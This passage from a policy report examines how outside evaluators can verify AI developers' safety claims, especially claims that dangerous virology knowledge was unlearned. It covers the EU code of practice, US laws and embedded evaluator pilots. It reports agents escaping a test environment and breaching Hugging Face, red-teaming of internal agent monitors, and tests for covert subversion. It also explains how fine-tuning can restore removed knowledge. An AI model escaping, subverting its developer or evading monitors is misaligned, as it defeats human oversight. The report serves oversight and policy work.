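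The code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period, not as a fixed minimum. That would still be much longer than the week or less that outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Does adequate access include the weights?

The chapter promises evaluators "adequate access to the model" but does not list weights among what they should receive. However, its list of internal signals ends with "other technical details", which is broad enough to cover weights. The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so a company should not be able to call access inappropriate merely because it would prefer not to grant it.

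Another part of the appendix requires evaluations to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out everything the model can do, and it gives fine-tuning as an example. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model. Outside evaluations have to follow the same appendix, so there is a good argument that outsiders checking an unlearning claim should be able to fine-tune the model.

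The code's background-check rule also suggests that the drafters expected some outsiders to have access to the weights, or something close to it. Companies must screen employees and contractors who might obtain "read or write access" to unreleased weights, and the provision on outside evaluators expressly preserves this requirement. Mentioning it there would have little purpose if evaluators could only send prompts.

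A developer could still cite the chapter's security rules, which require companies to limit how many people can access the weights. Companies must also consider security risks when deciding whether deeper access is adequate. But the same sentence requires them to put suitable security measures in place for the evaluation, so a security risk alone does not justify a refusal.

The code is clearer about model versions with fewer safeguards than the Commission's rules on compulsory access are. Its example is a helpful-only model, but a version from before unlearning should also count, because unlearning is a safeguard. If a developer filtered the training data instead, an unfiltered version would be a separate model that the developer may never have trained, and the chapter does not require the developer to create one.

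The right to relevant training data could matter almost as much if it covers the documents a developer used for unlearning, because those documents would strengthen a relearning test.

### How companies must test their safeguards

Under Appendix 3.3, the more a company relies on a safeguard working when it decides that a risk is acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including under attack. The chapter gives fine-tuning and jailbreaking as examples of attacks.

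The hypothetical developer in the virology case relies heavily on unlearning. If it considers the model safe because the knowledge is gone, the developer would need to try restoring that knowledge through fine-tuning, since a multiple-choice exam would not be a sufficient test under this appendix.

The developer might object that it keeps the weights on its own servers and does not let customers fine-tune the model. Measure 5.1 does allow companies to consider how they release a model when deciding how robust its safeguards must be. But the developer would then be relying on its filters and the security of the weights, rather than on unlearning. It should test those safeguards thoroughly and stop presenting the unlearning as the reason the model is safe.

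Even if a company accepts that fine-tuning is needed, the chapter sets no minimum amount of fine-tuning that a safeguard has to withstand, and it does not clearly require the outside evaluators to run this test. The company could have its own staff fine-tune the model, let outsiders only send it questions, and argue that the two evaluations together covered everything in the appendix.

### A "similarly safe" model

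A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the code was published or have passed a full risk assessment. The company must also know the reference model well, which the code assumes if the company developed it. Finally, the company must have no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

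The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on "light-weight" tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
- No known difference between the models, and nothing else the company has reason to believe, points to a material increase in risk.

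The limit on general ability excludes most new flagship models from the exemption. The virology developer could not use it for a model that was much more capable than its predecessors, even if the model appeared weak at virology. The exemption is more likely to cover a smaller model or a modest update.

Unlearning could make such a model look safer than it is. In an invented example, the reference model scores 40 per cent on a virology exam, and the new model, which has the same general ability, scores 28 per cent after unlearning. Fine-tuning would raise the reference model's score to 45 per cent and the new model's to 62 per cent. The new model passes the light-weight test, even though it would be more useful to anyone who managed to fine-tune it. The company could then avoid outside evaluation by relying on its claim that unlearning worked, which an outsider ought to check.

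A strict reading of the chapter would prevent this. The light-weight tests must follow the general rules on evaluation, which call for methods that bring out hidden abilities, and the company must allow a wide margin for measurement error. The experiments by Deeb and Roger and by Che and colleagues also give a company that has not run relearning tests good reason to doubt a low score produced by unlearning. But the company itself decides whether the exemption applies. If it uses the exemption, it must explain why in its Model Report, the safety report that signatories send to the AI Office, which is normally due only by the time the model goes on the market.

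### No qualified evaluator

The other exemption covers a company that looks for qualified evaluators early but fails to appoint any. The chapter's example of an adequate search is a public call lasting 20 business days. The company must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

This concession is reasonable when qualified evaluators are scarce. They are likely to be scarce for relearning tests on a frontier model with dangerous biological knowledge, because few organisations have both the biological expertise and the security to handle such a model. However, the exemption depends on a failure to "appoint" evaluators, so it could apply even when qualified ones exist. A developer might find a good team, offer it too little access or impossible contract terms, and then report that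 it had failed to appoint anyone. The AI Office could object that the search wasn't serious, but the text doesn't address this case directly.

The virology developer might not need the exemption. The chapter requires evaluators to have expertise in the risk and experience of evaluating models, but it doesn't specify any particular method. The developer could therefore appoint a biosecurity group that is good at questioning models but has never fine-tuned one. This group could satisfy the requirement for outside evaluation and still have no way of finding suppressed knowledge.

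If the search does fail, nobody outside the company would have checked whether the virology was gone, and that extra uncertainty should count heavily against the developer. The developer would need a larger safety margin or safeguards that did not depend on its claim to have removed the virology. It would still have to give evaluators access after release, because this exemption does not apply to Measure 3.5.

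### How the requirement developed

The first draft of the code, from 14 November 2024, already called for independent expert testing before deployment, by evaluators such as the AI Office and suitable third parties. The overall commitment applied only "as appropriate", with emphasis on the most severe risks. The drafters had not decided who would count as a suitable evaluator, and they asked whether outside assessment might sometimes be unnecessary or counterproductive.

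The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which followed on 19 December, went further on access. Signatories would commit to "working towards" grey-box and white-box access for more evaluators, inside and outside the company, after weighing how this could help or harm security. The final text replaced this aim with the list of activations, gradients and other signals. The list is more specific about what evaluators might receive, but signatories no longer promise to widen white-box access over time.

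Compulsory outside assessment had become arguably the most disputed measure in the code by the third draft, in March 2025, according to *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025). Industry representatives wanted it to remain voluntary. The main objections were that companies could test their own models and that compulsory assessment would hold back innovation. There were also few qualified assessors.

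Soder and Oueslati replied that a company that designs its own tests is in effect grading itself, and that testers of general-purpose models have unusual freedom to choose their methods. They noted that EU law already requires outside assessment of medical devices, boilers and very large online platforms. On innovation, they argued that outside assessment costs little compared with the millions or billions that companies spend on training. Without independent assessments, smaller firms that build products on these models would have to accept the risk or check the models themselves.

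The point about self-grading is convincing, especially for unlearning, where the choice of test can decide the result. The comparison with boilers is weaker because boilers have settled engineering standards. There is no agreed standard for how much fine-tuning an unlearned model should withstand, so two competent evaluators could reach different conclusions. That is a reason to publish methods and repeat tests, but it does not make a company's own assessment more reliable.

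Because assessors are in short supply, Soder and Oueslati proposed an exemption only for companies that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. The final code contains a similar exemption with the same time period, stated as 20 business days. It also exempts similarly safe models, which they had not proposed. Industry did not get a purely voluntary system within the code, although signing the code is voluntary.

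### Three levels of access

The code leaves companies and evaluators to argue about what access is appropriate in each case. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to make "appropriate" more concrete by defining three levels of access. The code's glossary mentions "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods as ways to do what is appropriate, and Charnock and colleagues matched one level to each.

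| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, reasoning text, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| 2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, output probabilities and filter responses | Also detailed methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
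| 3 | Also full activations and gradients, custom training objectives and direct access to the filters | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues consider level 1 the minimum that signatories must provide, and suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models. They recommend level 2 for significant jumps in ability and consider it "clearly within reach" for leading companies. They place white-box access at level 3 because, as far as they could tell from public information, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. They accept that the code can be interpreted in other ways.

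Level 1 is too low a minimum for an unlearning claim, because it doesn't include fine-tuning. The code defines best practice as what developers accept as best, so a minimum based on it would rise only when developers chose to offer more. Signatories also recognise in the code's opening principles that they will often need at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Queries cannot rule out suppressed knowledge, so level 2 is a more plausible minimum for the virology developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that level 3 may suit cases where a model's release depends on the evaluation.

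Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box, so a promise of "grey-box access" may or may not allow a relearning test. None of the three levels explicitly allows evaluators to rescale the weights directly, as Rosati and colleagues did. An evaluator who needs to do this should name the operation in the contract instead of relying on an access level or a term like "grey-box".

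### What the AI Office is working on

In June 2026, the European Commission's AI Office invited experts to help it decide how qualified and independent outside evaluators must be (*Call for participants*, 2026). Experts from 19 organisations attended the online workshop on 15 July, where the Office proposed a way to score evaluators on both criteria. Participants suggested clearer wording and ways to measure financial and managerial independence. The Office's report, published on 21 October, gives its current views, which may change.

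A scoring system would make it harder for a developer to appoint a friendly or unskilled evaluator, or to reject a good one and claim that nobody was qualified. It would be more useful for checking unlearning claims if it also scored experience with particular methods. The Office counted experience with white-box evaluations in favour of applicants to the workshop. The planned requirements apply to evaluators hired by developers, not to the experts the Commission appoints for its own compulsory evaluations.

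A second workshop, in January 2027, will discuss embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, defines this as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Office wants advice on access to training data, unreleased models and records of internal use. It also asks how long evaluators should stay, who should settle disputes about the scope of their work, and when a developer may redact or delay their findings.

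The workshop could change what the code requires in practice without any amendment to the text. Many of the code's duties refer to the state of the art, and signatories have agreed that the Safety and Security chapter should follow any guidance from the AI Office. The Office is only collecting proposals for now, but if it decided that embedded evaluation had become the state of the art for some risks, developers would find it harder to argue that API access was adequate.

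### Can a signatory keep outsiders away from the weights?

A signatory can probably comply without giving an outsider a copy of the weights. The code does not clearly require this, and evaluators can do everything at Charnock and colleagues' second level of access on the developer's machines.

A signatory's safety case determines whether it can also refuse outside fine-tuning. A company that relies on filters and account bans has a fairly good argument for offering only queries, reasoning text and a version without safeguards. The argument is much weaker for a company that relies on unlearning, because queries cannot test its claim. Such a company could still try to comply by fine-tuning the model in-house and leaving outsiders to query it, or by using one of the exemptions. The code's text gives the AI Office good grounds to reject the first approach, but no published decision settles the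 point.

The AI Office should at least be able to see which approach a company took. The Model Report must describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received, or the evaluators must send this information to the Office themselves. A company that used no outside evaluators must explain which exemption applied. If the explanation is poor, the Office can use its compulsory powers. The public may learn much less. CSET criticises the chapter for requiring companies to publish only summaries of these reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

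## What access do verifiers get where no law compels it?

The European Commission can order access to any general-purpose model offered in the EU, including those of American developers. The United States and Britain have no equivalent law, so verifiers there need the developer's consent. Companies began to offer much deeper access in the autumn of 2026, but none of the main arrangements covers an unlearning claim.

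### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. The report must describe the role of outside evaluators, but a company that used none can comply by saying so. The law gives nobody a right to query or fine-tune a model.

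Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition is narrow and centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. It did not cover the breach in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

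SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is more relevant to unlearning. A developer could break it by announcing that a model has no knowledge of biological weapons when its own tests showed that a little fine-tuning restored that knowledge. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and could ask a court for evidence from the developer. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could rely on this exemption more easily if it had never run a relearning test than if it had run one and ignored the result.

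Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act sets out what developers must write down and report, but does not oblige them to let anyone test a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

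### A federal bill that reaches the weights

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part. The department could request a system's weights, code, training data and architectural details. A developer that did not comply could not deploy the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

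For checking unlearning claims, the bill is in some ways stronger than the EU's rules. It mentions weights in the statute, whereas the AI Act leaves access to them to an implementing regulation that a developer could challenge. It also covers training data, which would help a tester choose material for a relearning test. And because compliance is a condition of deployment, the government could test a model before its public release.

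The bill has not become law. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. In late November 2026, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements for frontier companies as proposals.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with developers. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI said it had worked with both bodies and with private evaluators. It also said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints (versions saved during development) of its o3 model, as well as the final launch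 candidates.

The institutes have also had access designed for testing safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that both institutes had tested early versions of its classifiers, compared protected and unprotected versions of its models, and seen the classifiers' scores. OpenAI wrote that month that it had given the UK institute helpful-only models and the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for biological misuse.

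This access is close to what a verifier needs to test a claim about a deployed product, and considerably more than a customer gets. Neither company's account describes the institutes fine-tuning a model, which they would need to do to test an unlearning claim. The developer's consent also affects how long a test lasts.

### Private evaluators before September 2026

Private evaluators have worked under contracts that gave the developer a good deal of control. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The contracts also required confidentiality for the outputs of unreleased models, anything evaluators produced using those models, and the terms of the agreement.

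OpenAI gave evaluators in biology and cybersecurity versions of its models with and without safeguards. It said it reviewed evaluators' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several evaluators published their work. But under a contract that allows such review, a developer could stop an evaluator from publishing a failed relearning test on an unreleased model, and the public might not learn that the evaluator had run it.

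Access had widened somewhat by early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company provided its most capable internal models, along with the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

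### The September pledges

The Hugging Face breach increased the pressure on developers to give outsiders access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It calls for embedded evaluators with the same access as employees.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised stronger independent assessment of its models and safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the commitments covered training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo warned that the commitments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their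 findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant pledge as a promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Under that wording, a developer could keep its promise without giving them access to the weights.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published four areas for outside assessment and seven principles. One principle gives the developer time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. This is sensible when an assessor has found a working jailbreak, but it also means that the public may hear about a false claim only after the developer has replaced the model.

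### Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) summarises the announced terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident inspectors in large banks.

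OpenAI announced its first phase on 16 November, with four organisations. Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks on site from early December. The other two are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks.

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Internal tools and staff, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams |
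| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and some staff |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Analysis of the internals of models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly a test of its monitors | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
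| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with unedited reasoning, including at least one internal model, and selected test records |

These arrangements go well beyond API access. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes source code and training data among the resources that evaluators may receive, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire's work is the clearest case of access to a model's internals, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, although Goodfire will also publish some findings.

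A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, but "access to checkpoints" may only mean that the evaluator can send prompts to a version of the model from partway through training. That is very useful for seeing when an unwanted behavior appeared. A relearning test also requires the ability to train the checkpoint, which none of these descriptions expressly includes.

Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to allowing one. If Anthropic's own risk teams can fine-tune models, METR could argue that employee-like access should include fine-tuning. METR would still have to ask for the computing power and a version of the model from before unlearning.

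### Is this employee-level access?

Several people who follow the OpenAI programme consider it much narrower than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none has access to the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

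Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce can ask for more as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

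The restrictions on conversation matter less for an unlearning claim than for most subjects in these pilots, because a tester can measure how much unlearned knowledge returns without reading anyone's messages. But employees know which earlier versions exist and which internal tests gave awkward results, and a tester who cannot talk to them freely may never learn what to ask for.

### Who decides what the public learns?

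The new terms give evaluators more freedom to publish than OpenAI's 2025 contracts did. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

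Apollo Research will publish two reports from its work at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the agreement.

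Under a further rule, Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from reports based on a misunderstood remark, but it also lets the company keep an accurate remark out of the report if no document or test supports it.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

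The ban on results about internal models would make it much harder to publish a test of an unlearning claim. Such a test compares the released model with the version from before unlearning, which the developer would normally keep in-house. Under terms like Transluce's, an evaluator could report that the released model scored 62 per cent after fine-tuning but not that the earlier version had scored 70. Without the second figure, a reader could not tell how much of the original knowledge had returned.

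### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

After the breach, outside investigators received much less access than was later pledged in September. Goyal and colleagues call their work the only external investigation of the incident. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, investigating only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

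METR calls the work a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration (METR). Investigators can learn a lot about an incident from records of what the agents did, but without access to the model they cannot change one detail of the situation and see whether the model does the same thing again. The researchers did not have even black-box access to the model that mattered most.

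Agreeing the questions beforehand also limits investigators' ability to find out what went wrong. If they find an eighth question in the records on the third day, they have no right to pursue it. A short inquiry can still be worthwhile when other companies run similar agents and need to know quickly what happened, but it is a poor substitute for a full one. No American law gave anyone the power to order more.

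### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR more generous voluntary access for a study of how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay METR.

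The access let METR check a public claim by Anthropic. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the speedup did exceed a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

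In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders could not have reached that second conclusion from the public report, and Anthropic would probably have preferred a different one.

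METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public got METR's conclusions without it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

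Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, since describing what speeds up AI research also tells others how to do it. But METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

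The missing evidence matters more because the results are uncertain. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same documents might have reached a different estimate, and readers cannot judge how likely that is.

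A year earlier, METR could point to more public evidence. In its October 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic cited was in the public version. The difference shows that how much the public can check depends on the subject, even with the same developer and evaluator. Because the two studies asked different questions, it doesn't show that Anthropic has become more secretive in general.

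The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. The narrower categories in the October announcement should allow fewer redactions. Under them, METR could probably publish the result of a relearning test, because a recovery rate is not customer data, legal advice or a description of the model's architecture. But if the test showed exactly which material restored dangerous knowledge, METR itself would have good reason to leave that detail out.

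Even for this assessment, METR worked from records and interviews rather than testing a model directly. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. That was reasonable for a question about the pace of research, but it means that one of the deepest outside studies of an AI company so far sets no precedent for letting outsiders alter a model.

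### The case for flexible agreements

Developers have some good arguments for keeping access voluntary, at least for now. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A voluntary agreement lets a trusted evaluator see this material and tell the public what it implies. The company and the evaluator can also match the access to the question. Apollo needs training records to find out whether training rewarded subversion, whereas a tester checking a refusal rate mainly needs to query the model.

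Agreements can also take effect quickly. Anthropic started giving METR employee-like access about a month after its pledge, while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has been in Congress for more than a year. Agreements can cover models that are still in training, where a developer could dispute the Commission's power to demand access. At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run, and within agreed limits it can set its own priorities and revise its tests as it learns more.

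Verifiers have also found failures through voluntary access. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, as a METR employee had done at Anthropic in March. Both developers allowed these exercises and let METR publish the results, which they would not have done if they only wanted favourable reports.

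### Why consent is a weak basis

A developer that grants access voluntarily can grant less than it promised. OpenAI promised "employee-like access" in September, but one of its partners says its November programme is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to run them, but suspects that the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and did not mention the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

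Because access depends on the developer's consent, an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may not be invited back, and it has no legal right to be. None of the developers discussed here has publicly withdrawn access for this reason, but when a contract lasts only six weeks or four months, the developer can end access by not renewing it.

The companies that volunteer may also not be the ones that most need checking. Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges after a public scandal and under close press attention. A developer that gets less attention, or expects a bad result, has less reason to invite verifiers. The pledges give verifiers no access to a company that makes an unlearning claim and declines every request to test it.

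The developers' argument about flexibility doesn't really answer these objections. A law could let the verifier and the developer agree on the details of a test without letting the developer refuse it altogether. OpenAI is right that embedded evaluation has no settled standards, and a rigid rule written now might require the wrong access. The AI Office's workshop in January will collect proposals on this. Until then, voluntary agreements are a good way to learn what evaluators need.

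### Has anyone tested an unlearning or safeguard claim?

Outsiders have tested safeguards by agreement several times. The two government institutes attacked the filters meant to stop customers from misusing models, and METR attacked the systems that watch for misbehaviour by a company's own agents. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will cover the claim that a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt at subversion. These tests concern a model's behaviour or the systems around it, and most require little or no change to the weights.

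The nearest precedent for a relearning test is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. OpenAI tested whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the model to a dangerous level of ability in biology or cybersecurity. It ran the fine-tuning itself and, over several weeks, showed its methods and test transcripts to outside assessors, who recommended improvements. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

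OpenAI said it did not ask the assessors to repeat the work because doing so required infrastructure and expertise that are rare outside large AI companies. Many evaluators probably did lack these, but a developer can solve part of the problem by lending its own computers. OpenAI has agreed to do so in the new pilots, where it provides Apollo with tools and computing power and pays for Transluce's.

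A review of methods is useful because many relearning tests fail through poor design, for example by using the wrong training text or too few settings. Reviewers can point out these flaws before the developer spends money on the experiment, but they still depend on the developer to run it properly and report what happened. For gpt-oss, this dependence ended when OpenAI published the weights and anyone could try the fine-tuning, which reviewers of a closed model could not do.

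The published terms of the OpenAI pilots and of METR's access at Anthropic do not mention a test of whether removed knowledge comes back. One reason may be that neither company relies heavily on unlearning. Anthropic, for example, relies on other safeguards for Fable 5.1. The pilots were also a response to incidents in which agents escaped from tests, rather than ones in which customers extracted forbidden knowledge. If the developer of a closed model did base its safety case on unlearning, an evaluator could ask to fine-tune the model under one of these arrangements, but the developer could refuse.

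## What does EU platform data-access law show about researcher access?

Neither the AI Act nor developers' voluntary agreements give an academic who doubts an unlearning claim the right to test the model. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, does give researchers a right to the internal data of large online platforms. It is probably the closest legal precedent for a researcher's right to test AI models, though it has produced little access so far.

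The right covers only platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large because at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month. There are about 25 of these, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

### Three routes to a platform's data

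Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that applies the Act. The Commission and the coordinator in the country where a platform has its EU base can demand data to check whether the platform is complying. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, adds that platforms must explain their algorithms to regulators. These powers resemble the Commission's power over AI models, because in both cases officials choose what to investigate.

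Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can obtain data that the platform does not publish. A researcher applies to a coordinator for access to specified data for one project. If the coordinator in the platform's home country approves, it sends the platform a binding "reasoned request". The project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or assess what the platform does about them. These risks include illegal content and harm to elections, public security and public health.

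Article 40(12) covers public data, such as posts anyone can read. Researchers ask the platform for it directly, usually because they need more posts than they could collect by hand. The conditions are lighter, and researchers at nonprofit associations qualify as well as academics, as ANCOM's *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40* explains. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, says it expects researchers to consider this route before they apply for anything more.

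### An application for TikTok's data

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe what happened to their own application for non-public data, one of the earliest. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election. Hidden influencer marketing and political live streams on TikTok had seemingly helped some candidates reach more voters. The team asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not supply reliably. It also asked for non-public material, including TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines and posts that users had reported.

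The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the Commission opened its online portal for applications. The detailed rules took effect the next day. They are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a delegated act, meaning a set of rules that the Commission adopts under a power granted by the main law. To become vetted, researchers have to meet seven criteria:

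- They belong to a research organisation.
- They are independent of commercial interests.
- They disclose who funds the research.
- They can keep the data secure and confidential.
- The data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate.
- The research concerns systemic risks in the EU or measures against them.
- They will publish the results free of charge.

Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the platform's home country. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied to the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch law to apply. But TikTok's EU base is in Ireland, so the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion, and the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, decided the application under Irish law.

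On 19 February 2026, about 80 working days after the researchers applied, the Irish regulator rejected their application because it failed five of the seven criteria. They had not proved that they worked at their universities, because they had sent documents in a language the regulator does not accept. The regulator also wanted more information about their commercial independence, their security measures, their choice of data and time frames, and what they would publish. It apparently accepted that the project concerned a systemic risk.

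Two members of the team had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on Article 40, so they knew the subject better than most applicants. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they had treated a legal procedure like a grant application. They also admit that they applied too early, before the Dutch and Irish authorities had published much of their guidance. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Universities that apply together also need contracts that settle who is liable if data leaks.

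### From approval to access

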